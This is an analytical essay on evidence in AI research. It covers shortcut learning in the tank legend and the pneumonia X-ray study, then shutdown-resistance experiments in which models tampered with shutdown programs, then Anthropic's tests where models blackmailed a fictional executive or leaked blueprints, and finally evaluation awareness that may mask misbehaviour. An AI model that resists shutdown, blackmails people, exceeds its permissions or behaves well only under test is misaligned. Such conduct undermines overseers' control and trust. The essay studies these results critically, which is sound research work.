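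### A documented case of shortcut learning

Models do learn shortcuts like the one in the tank story. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent from Indiana. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well by identifying which hospital system an image came from.

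The researchers measured success by the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the new Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone scored 0.861, because more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai.

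A second network correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images as coming from NIH, which showed that an X-ray's origin can be detected from the image. Zech and colleagues then ran what amounts to an ablation, choosing new training sets that differed only in the balance of pneumonia between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia in the training images | Score at the same hospitals | Score in Indiana |
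|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the disease, the network scored higher on data from the hospitals it was trained on and lower on data from elsewhere. This is much stronger evidence for a shortcut than the first drop in score, which could have had other causes, such as different labelling standards. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the difference between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates clearly affected what the networks learned.

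### What the legend gets wrong

The legend is right that testing a network on photographs held back from the same collection won't expose the fault. Zech and colleagues' X-ray network also passed that kind of test. But in most versions of the legend, the network can only guess when given the next set of pictures, and then somebody looks at the photographs and sees why. The X-ray network still scored 0.815 in Indiana. A hospital that tested it only on its own patients would have had little reason to suspect a fault, and one that saw a modest drop might have blamed its equipment.

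Looking at the images would not have settled the matter either. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient strongly indicated which hospital had taken an X-ray, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without them. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated emergency X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The researchers had to go through the images by hand before they realised that the emergency department's scans were stored with black and white reversed.

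The weather in the legend also matched the tanks purely by accident, so new photographs would fix the problem, but a hospital's link with disease can be real. Many of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and a portable scanner is a sign that a patient is very sick. A model that relies on such signs may predict well but be of little use to a doctor who wants to know what is in the lungs.

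Branwen argues that modern methods make the original fault unlikely, since engineers routinely adjust the brightness of training images and start from networks that already recognise shapes. That is convincing for brightness, but Branwen also doubts that biased data is a particularly serious or common problem. The X-ray results count against this view, since performance fell significantly at an outside hospital in three of the five comparisons Zech and colleagues made.

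### Whether an untrue story can still be useful

Fraser wrote that it "doesn't really matter" whether the tank story is true, because it illustrates the problem perfectly. Hamilton defended the drone story in a similar way, saying that nobody needed to run the experiment. Imaginary examples can be useful when an argument depends only on logic. The case of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle, for instance, is invented but still shows what is wrong with the but-for test. But people tell the tank and drone stories as evidence of what machines actually do, and logic alone can't provide that evidence.

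Hamilton called the outcome of the drone story plausible, while Shanahan did not think it could have happened as described. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the military's ability to use AI safely. Imagining such failures early is part of an officer's job, and a thought experiment can suggest something to test. But this one's result was invented, so it supports neither the fear of such a failure nor Horowitz's reassurance.

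The tank story may not be a good warning. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, knew the legend but still made the same kind of mistake. He had students photograph 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one kind at a time. His classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image areas it relied on showed that it was using bubbles in the alcohol, which differed from day to day. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". His story is more useful than the legend because it includes a method for finding the fault and a way to prevent it, by photographing the specimens in random order.

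### What tracing a source can prove

Tracing a story can show how many witnesses it has. Twenty versions of the tank story contain no evidence of a failure if they all go back to Fredkin's remark. Tracing can also show which details were added later.

It is much harder to prove that nothing happened. How much a fruitless search should count depends on how likely a real event was to leave a record that someone could find:

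$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{no record found} \mid \text{it happened})}{P(\text{no record found} \mid \text{it did not})}$$

The bottom term is close to 1. If a real failure had a 90% chance of leaving a findable record, finding none cuts the odds that it happened to a tenth. If secrecy reduced that chance to 50%, finding none only halves the odds. Kaufman's search shows how easily people read too much into a missing record. He first argued that such a project could only have taken place five to ten years before 1992, then corrected himself when a reader sent him Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper.

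Branwen argues that other Army projects of this kind would have left declassified reports by now. The CIA has released at least one such report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, whose contents list includes an "adaptive learning program" and "tanks-versus-background experiments". The archives may therefore hold more work of this kind than Branwen found, though this is not evidence that a network mistook the weather for tanks. The wording at the top of Branwen's page, "probably never happened", is safer than "definitely not real as usually told" further down.

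The drone story was easier to trace because it led to a living speaker, who withdrew it within days. But Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, or find out who outside the military had devised the thought experiment.

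## AI models that avoided shutdown in tests: self-preservation or unclear instructions

In 2025, researchers published transcripts of a test in which AI models interfered with an attempt to switch them off. Others soon reproduced the behaviour, so the dispute is about its cause. The models may have acted to survive, to finish their work, or because their instructions were unclear.

### The test and the first headlines

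Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave each model some simple maths problems on a computer that the model operated by typing commands. The model had to request the problems one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that its next request would shut the computer down. It could make the request anyway and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or first tamper with the shutdown program.

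OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. The researchers then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still prevented the shutdown in some runs: Codex-mini in 12 of 100, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied with the instruction in place. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 3 never resisted, with or without the instruction.

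Many headlines attributed the models' behavior to a will to live. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* added in its headline that the models "might be developing a new 'survival drive'". ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025) stated the drive as fact, although the article's first sentence said only that models "could be developing" one. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* said that some chatbots "are learning to fight for their survival". Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026) still compared such models to HAL 9000, the rogue computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

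Palisade Research had itself listed a survival drive among its hypotheses, so journalists did not invent the idea. But by the time of the autumn headlines, Palisade considered another explanation more likely. Live Science reported, well below its headline, that the researchers suspected training had taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions.

### What Google DeepMind changed

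Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built their own version of the test from the published transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro could submit its answers only at the end, so accepting the shutdown meant failing the maths task. They also used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if Gemini requested the next problem immediately after the warning. If it paused to save its work, the run counted as non-compliant. They ran each version 1,000 times.

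| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers also read what Gemini wrote to itself after the shutdown message. In runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish the task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of these runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This is a form of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. The 89 per cent figure comes from Gemini's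 own classifications, and people checked a sample of them.

If Gemini resisted shutdown because it did not know which of two orders to obey, telling it which took priority should have ended the resistance, and it did. But the new prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because in some earlier runs it had stopped acting, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the 16 per cent of failures therefore seem to have been mistaken attempts to obey, so stating the priority can't explain all of the improvement.

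The warning about replacement gives the model more to lose from shutdown while keeping the instruction clear. A strong survival drive should have produced some resistance, but there was none in 1,000 runs, which suggests a true resistance rate below about 0.3 per cent.

Moving the shutdown to the end is the cleanest change, because it left the original, less clear instructions alone. Once a model has submitted its answers, resisting shutdown no longer helps it finish the maths, but any motive to keep running would be as strong as before. Gemini always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these last three versions.

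Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, although they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. They classed the danger as accidental, meaning that neither the user nor the model intends harm, and distinguished it from misalignment, which they described as a model pursuing its own agenda.

### Clearer instructions, more models

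While the DeepMind team was writing up its results, Palisade Research published a follow-up with four clearer prompts. The strongest said that allowing shutdown should "take priority over literally any other instruction". These prompts reduced the sabotage, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the shutdown. Codex-mini did so in 47 per cent of runs when told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

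That figure is not comparable with Codex-mini's earlier 12 in 100, because the researchers had since changed the set-up in ways that increased resistance. The largest effect came from moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. This made the models less obedient, even though OpenAI trains them to put developers' instructions first, and Palisade Research does not know why.

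The DeepMind researchers tried these clearer prompts in their version of the test and found them less effective than their own wording. They took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends on how people phrase the instructions. But the result also exposes a weakness in their explanation, because most readers would call "literally any other instruction" clear. If a prompt counts as clear only once the models obey it, no result could count against the claim that unclear instructions were to blame.

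*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) extended the Palisade experiments to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The clarity and placement of the shutdown instruction both affected the results, and models were again less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt. But some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Live Science reported that Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent under the stricter wording.

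*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI. It presents the DeepMind work as a later investigation that explained much of what Schlatter and colleagues had found. In fact, the DeepMind work came first. The DeepMind team was responding to the early results, and it did not test Grok 4.

### Separating the behaviour, its triggers and its motive

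The behaviour occurs in several companies' models and in two independently built versions of the test. Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does from evidence of why it does it. They accept that the first can be enough to justify monitoring and further investigation, so developers don't have to establish a motive before taking precautions.

There is also good evidence that unclear instructions raise the rate of shutdown resistance for many models. For Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, unclear wording passes the but-for test, since the resistance vanished when DeepMind clarified it. The unfinished task passes too, because the resistance also vanished when the shutdown came after the maths. Something about the models themselves also passes, since Claude 4 Opus and Grok 3 had the same instructions as o3 and never interfered. Blaming the wording alone repeats Amazon's mistake of blaming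 the permissions alone. No wording tried so far has removed the behaviour in Grok 4, so its training seems the more useful place to look for a cause.

The claim that models want to survive has the weakest support. The best evidence for it comes from a version of the test in which Palisade Research warned models that the computer held their only copy and that after a shutdown "you will never run again". Every model in that experiment resisted substantially more often with the warning. A similar warning from DeepMind had no effect, but it came with instructions that had already eliminated resistance. Perhaps a threat to the model increases resistance only when the instructions leave the model some choice.

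Even so, the effect of the warning has other possible causes. The Palisade researchers thought the models had probably recognised the scenario as fiction. They also suggested that a model might be imitating characters in its training data that try to avoid death, "like an actor in an improv scene".

Another experiment favours the explanation based on training. An outside researcher reran the Palisade code with a prompt that presented the exercise as a scoring scheme, in which a model that had received the warning earned points only if the shutdown happened. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and Codex-mini did so once. When the prompt also included a line about the model never running again, there were at most two cases of avoidance per 100 runs. The researcher had refined the prompt on two of these models and had cleared up other confusing details, so the scoring scheme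 may not fully explain the results. Still, if these models have a survival drive, it can't be very strong, because they almost always allowed the shutdown when it earned them points.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the motive by removing the unfinished task. They gave a model the test scores of an existing AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. The model answered once as the existing system and once as the replacement. They counted how often it chose to keep the existing system in the first role but to install the replacement in the second, although the scores were the same both times. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it 3.5 per cent of the time.

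This shows bias, but it isn't clear that the bias is about survival. The same model argued for both systems, and neither was really the model itself. A lawyer who argues for whichever side is paying would score high without being in any danger. Migliarini and colleagues also found the bias strongest when the scores were close, which is when an advocate has the most room to argue. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a different test of whether a small model chooses to stay on. It is more cautious, and says that such a choice does not demonstrate a motive or intention.

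### Why finishing the task may be the worrying part

DeepMind's explanation is reassuring only if resisting shutdown to finish a task is less dangerous than resisting it to survive. Some critics of the reanalysis think resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly the behavior to fear. They point to instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, help with almost any goal. On this view, an AI model can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival, as long as it has a goal and is intelligent enough to notice that it can't reach that goal once it is off.

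Critics also doubted that the original instructions were that unclear, since a student who has agreed to give up a pen on request during a maths quiz would not normally hide it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. A player who finds the key and hears a voice say that taking it will end the game might well assume that the puzzle is to get round the voice. Gemini's written reasoning fits this comparison, but a model that mistakes a real shutdown for a puzzle would still be dangerous.

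The deeper disagreement is about how far instructions can control such behaviour. The DeepMind researcher distinguished a model that protects its current task from one with a lasting preference for its own survival. The first kind is fairly manageable if developers can write a rule that overrides the task and the model obeys it. The critics answered that a model can avoid shutdown without a lasting preference, because it can work out afresh in every conversation that staying on is useful. A rule about shutdown also doesn't cover other harmful steps that might help with a task, and nobody can list them all.

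The researcher conceded that a general instruction to follow the user's intent would probably not have stopped the resistance, since the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. This supports the critics, because general rules matter most in situations that nobody foresaw. But the test is still not evidence of a survival drive. Both sides expect a model to resist when shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, so the resistance doesn't show which side is right. A test with no assigned goal would be more informative, and Anthropic tried one in its blackmail experiments.

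### How far to trust a model's own account

Both teams looked for motives in what the models wrote. OpenAI does not let outsiders see its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so Palisade Research asked the models to explain their behavior afterwards. Many wrote that they had needed to finish the task. One added that a shutdown would also have stopped it "from ever running again", which readers could quote as evidence of a survival drive. Others wrote that they had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, although they had received the opposite instruction.

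*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors in a decision and correctly describes how they guided it. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and notes that models often follow hints without mentioning them.

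Faithfulness is hard to measure. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two scoring methods to the same kind of experiment and got overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it never mentions the hint, which would make some of the low scores misleading.

Explanations given after the event seem even less reliable. *Lie to Me* found, using a rough keyword count, that one OpenAI model acknowledged hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning but in none of its final answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models fail to acknowledge their own reasoning's influence on their outputs. Gemini's reasoning at the moment of the warning is therefore better evidence than the later explanations from OpenAI's models.

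The written reasoning is still imperfect evidence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the nine models it tested often went on reasoning after they had settled on an answer. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. Avoiding a shutdown takes some planning, so what Gemini wrote about how to do it probably guided its actions. It had less need to write down why, so its stated reasons could more easily have had no effect on what it did.

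*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing any explanation of a model's behavior by whether it predicts what the model does when someone edits the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

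An experiment contradicted one of the explanations that Palisade Research collected. Models said they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user and the developer's instructions ranked higher. If so, putting it among the developer's instructions should have made them obey, but they sabotaged the shutdown more often. Gemini's stated concern for its maths task has better support. If that concern was the reason, Gemini should comply when the task is finished or when the shutdown clearly matters more, and DeepMind confirmed both predictions. Those experiments support DeepMind's explanation much more strongly than the passages that suggested it.

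Passing the test does not show what happens inside a model, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none helped the agent predict the effect of edited prompts, so for now looking inside a model cannot replace changing the test and rerunning it.

### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute find the same weaknesses across the field of research on AI scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers did not intend. The paper compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

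A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected such moments without asking how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. His longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

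Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human intentions. They treat shutdown tests as an example of contradictory instructions. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody will be alarmed, yet they consider this formally equivalent to many scheming results. They suggest testing whether models waver as much when the story is harmless.

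That would be a useful control, and the DeepMind experiments did something similar by changing one part of the scenario at a time. But the dessert comparison has limits. "Wavering" describes Codex-mini, which interfered in 12 of 100 runs, better than it describes a model that interferes 97 per cent of the time. Also, recommending either dessert is an ordinary answer to the question, whereas a model that tampers with a shutdown program does something nobody requested.

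A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and accepted much of its argument about anecdotes and controls. But he argued that controls matter less when the aim is to find any failure, because a single example can disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. Summerfield and colleagues had compared such examples to one wrong line call by a tennis player, which could be cheating or a mistake. Both points are sound, because one sabotaged run proves that a model can disobey but gives almost no evidence of why it did.

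Summerfield and colleagues objected to human terms such as "belief" and "desire", comparing a model to an actor, whose crimes on stage reveal nothing about the actor's own wishes. The researcher firmly rejected this objection, replying that users mostly deal with the character, so the character's apparent beliefs and desires are what matter for safety. This is a good answer about danger, since a model playing a computer that refuses to die could disable a real shutdown. But the remedy would still depend on the cause. If the model is copying stories about rogue computers, developers might change the stories it learns from or the role they give it. If training has rewarded it for finishing tasks even when that meant ignoring instructions, they would need to change the rewards.

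## Claude's blackmail in tests: what caused it and what ended it

In 2025, Anthropic reported that, in a test, its model Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed a fictional executive to stop him from shutting it down. A year later, the company explained where the behaviour had come from and reported that its newer models no longer did it. The explanations of why the blackmail occurred and why it stopped rest on different experiments, so one can be well supported even if the other isn't.

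### The test and the rates across models

In the scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw a company's email and could send messages without anyone's approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. From the emails, it learned that the company was adopting a more global outlook and that an executive named Kyle would replace it that afternoon with a model that shared this outlook. It also learned that Kyle was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the replacement.

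The researchers made blackmail look like the only option. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive could not be reached, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The team also kept rewriting the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models. The blackmail rates therefore show what models can do under pressure, but are weak evidence of how often they would do it in real use. Anthropic knew of no real case at the time.

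The team ran each version 100 times on 16 models from several developers. One variant kept the threat of replacement but gave the model no goal, and the emails said that its successor would have the same priorities. Another removed the threat and offered a different temptation, in which a rival firm that shared the model's goal asked it for secret blueprints. These are the results for eight of the models:

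| Model | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat only | Leaking blueprints, with the goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
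| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the scenario included neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and there was one leak. The pressures in the scenario therefore pass the but-for test, although different models responded to different ones. GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when it had a goal to defend, while Opus 4 blackmailed in most runs even without one. Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation here than in the shutdown tests, because Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37 per cent of runs when the researchers told it not to use personal affairs as leverage.

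### Three explanations of the failure

The variants show what set off the blackmail, but they don't explain why models responded to pressure in that way. In May 2026, Anthropic said that the likely origin was internet text portraying AI as evil, and headlines reported that science fiction was to blame. The technical report behind the announcement, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, is more careful. It considers three hypotheses:

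- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
- Claude had picked up a bad habit from other training, such as the training that improves its abilities.
- Safety training had left a gap, so in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on patterns from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

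Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, which was enough for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to act as an agent with access to a company's email. They think Claude read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, and that it "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories".

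The headlines therefore had some basis, but they left out the gap. Models from different developers were presumably trained on much of the same science fiction, yet their blackmail rates ranged from 0 to 96 per cent. Later Claude models were presumably trained on it too. If the report is right, the blackmail required both the fiction and the gap, just as the AWS outage required both the deletion and the loose permissions, and Anthropic controlled only the gap.

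### How strong the evidence for a gap is

In one experiment, researchers changed only the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although it still misbehaved at a high rate under its own name. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the character of Claude. The AI in the blackmail test was called Alex. But the experiment does not show where the other characters' bad behaviour came from.

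The team also tried to change how a model predicts AIs will behave. They took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it further on invented documents, and then gave it some general chat training. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on a large collection of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

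Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail or similar tests. The Next Web (2026) wrongly wrote that the characters faced "the same kinds of cornering scenarios". The mistake matters because a story about an AI that refuses to blackmail someone would be close to practising for the test, whereas these stories had to work by changing the model's behaviour more generally.

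To test the other two hypotheses, Kutasov and colleagues further trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Misbehaviour did not increase, and the versions that behaved better at the start still did at the end. According to Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, the ordinary version's rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This is good evidence that the safety rewards did not encourage blackmail.

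The experiment is weaker evidence about training for abilities, because its reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. An ablation that added coding and other agent tasks would have tested that hypothesis more directly. The shorter account doesn't face this difficulty because it merges the two hypotheses about training into one about "misaligned rewards".

The models in the document experiments had received only light chat training after pretraining, yet their blackmail rate without the added documents was 65 per cent. Heavy training for abilities is therefore not necessary for the behaviour. Such training could still have made the behaviour worse in Claude 4, and the chat transcripts came from Anthropic's production training, so the models may have picked up some habits from them.

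### Why the remedy does not identify the cause

Good stories reduced blackmail, so it is tempting to conclude that bad stories had caused it. But a remedy is weak evidence about a cause, as with Amazon's compulsory review. How much weight this one deserves depends on how likely it was to work under each explanation:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{good stories help} \mid \text{evil-AI fiction was the cause})}{P(\text{good stories help} \mid \text{something else was})}$$

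Thousands of examples of well-behaved AIs would probably help whether or not science fiction caused the blackmail. If, for illustration, they had a 90 per cent chance of helping if science fiction was the cause and a 75 per cent chance if it wasn't, then seeing them help would multiply the odds that science fiction was the cause by only 1.2.

Pretraining data other than stories about evil AI could plausibly explain the blackmail. The scenario combines a secret affair, a villain and a deadline, which are familiar from thrillers about people. A model could have learned to continue such a plot from those thrillers, without having read about evil computers. Anthropic had also warned in 2025 that models might use the affair just because the prompt made it prominent. Kutasov and colleagues also admit that they don't know what made the stories work. They wrote many of them to show good "mental health",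 such as setting boundaries and staying calm, but they say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

Researchers could test the suspected cause directly by training two models from scratch on the same text, except that for one model they would replace stories and articles about hostile AI with an equal amount of other writing. Both models would then get the same later training and take the blackmail test. A third model, trained without thrillers about human blackmailers, would show whether the AI villains mattered or just the plot. Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments that add text to a model's training, but none that removes the suspect text.

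Adding evil-AI stories to the training data and measuring whether blackmail increases would take fewer resources. But this would show only whether such stories can cause the behaviour, not whether they did so in Claude 4.

### Which training reduced the misbehaviour

The evidence about what makes Claude behave better is stronger, because the researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and compared them. The rates below are averages over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They can't be compared with the 96 per cent for Opus 4, which comes from the blackmail test alone. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.

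| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The plain refusals had surprisingly little effect, even though every example showed an AI turning down a temptation very like those in the tests. To get the better examples, the researchers temporarily instructed the model, for example, to weigh its ethical duties and be open about its uncertainty, then deleted these instructions and trained on the responses. The results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

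The advice data looked much less like the tests, because a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma and Claude only had to give advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asked whether to let automated defences act with less human approval. Claude advised first finding out why an earlier automated response had cut off 47,000 customers.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing it the behaviour alone. Their ablation supports a slightly broader claim, that having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better was essential. When they left out this step, the last in preparing the advice, the rate rose to 19 per cent. But rewriting an answer can change its judgement and tone as well as its reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could delete only the explanations from the finished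 answers and train on what was left.

### The models that had practised for the test

Anthropic's shorter account says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, "has achieved a perfect score" on the test, meaning that it never blackmails. According to the technical report, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on artificial scenarios similar to the test. Someone who read only the shorter account would naturally credit the reasons, the constitution and the stories for every perfect score, including Haiku 4.5's.

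The run of perfect scores therefore begins with Sonnet 4.5, a model that had been trained on scenarios similar to the test. As with the tank classifier in the legend, its good results on familiar examples did not fully carry over to new ones. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. In the experiments on Sonnet 4, training on similar scenarios also improved the test scores without improving the results of a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

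Opus 4.5 and later models provide a fairer test of the new methods, since Anthropic kept scenarios like these out of their training. However, the company also changed other training data, tasks and rewards between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, so the zero blackmail rate reflects all the changes combined, not just the new methods. Newer models may also have an advantage because their pretraining data may include the blackmail scenario, which Anthropic published after Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had finished pretraining.

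Anthropic's documents also differ on how well Haiku 4.5 scored. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the report on tests that Anthropic published with the model, gives it an "almost perfect" rate on a set of scenarios that included blackmail, with a handful of bad cases that may have been misunderstandings. Seven months later, Anthropic used the same model as the starting point for its perfect record on blackmail. Both claims could be true if the bad cases came from the other scenarios. But the card does not give full results, because the model's frequent remarks that it was being tested "largely invalidated" the scenarios.

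### Whether the models behaved well because they recognised a test

Evaluation awareness is the most serious alternative explanation for the good scores, because a model that behaves well only in tests scores the same as one that behaves well everywhere.

The 2025 study had already linked blackmail to whether Opus 4 said its situation was real. In 500 runs, the researchers told the model to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and a model's stated belief may not reflect what guides its actions.

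When asked whether the situation was real or a test, Opus 4 called it real in 21.4 per cent of runs and a test in 64.8 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. Even if it blackmailed Kyle in every run without a verdict, its overall blackmail rate was at most 30 per cent, compared with 86 or 96 per cent when it wasn't asked. Thinking about tests seems to have reduced blackmail substantially, unless the instruction to deliberate made the model more careful.

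Newer models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports only two deceptive actions in about 52,000 runs of the blackmail test and similar scenarios. It also includes findings from two outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in its own scenarios, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

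### Suppressing the awareness

Anthropic then tried to reduce Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed. A model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that corresponds roughly to a concept. For example, Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity for a sentence about an AI "undergoing testing" and for a similar one about an AI having a conversation, and used the difference as a direction. Subtracting that direction while the model works should weaken its representation of being tested. The team tried 14 directions, including some for fiction and suspicious content.

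| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 normally mentioned a test | Misbehaviour normally | Highest misbehaviour with awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4's misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

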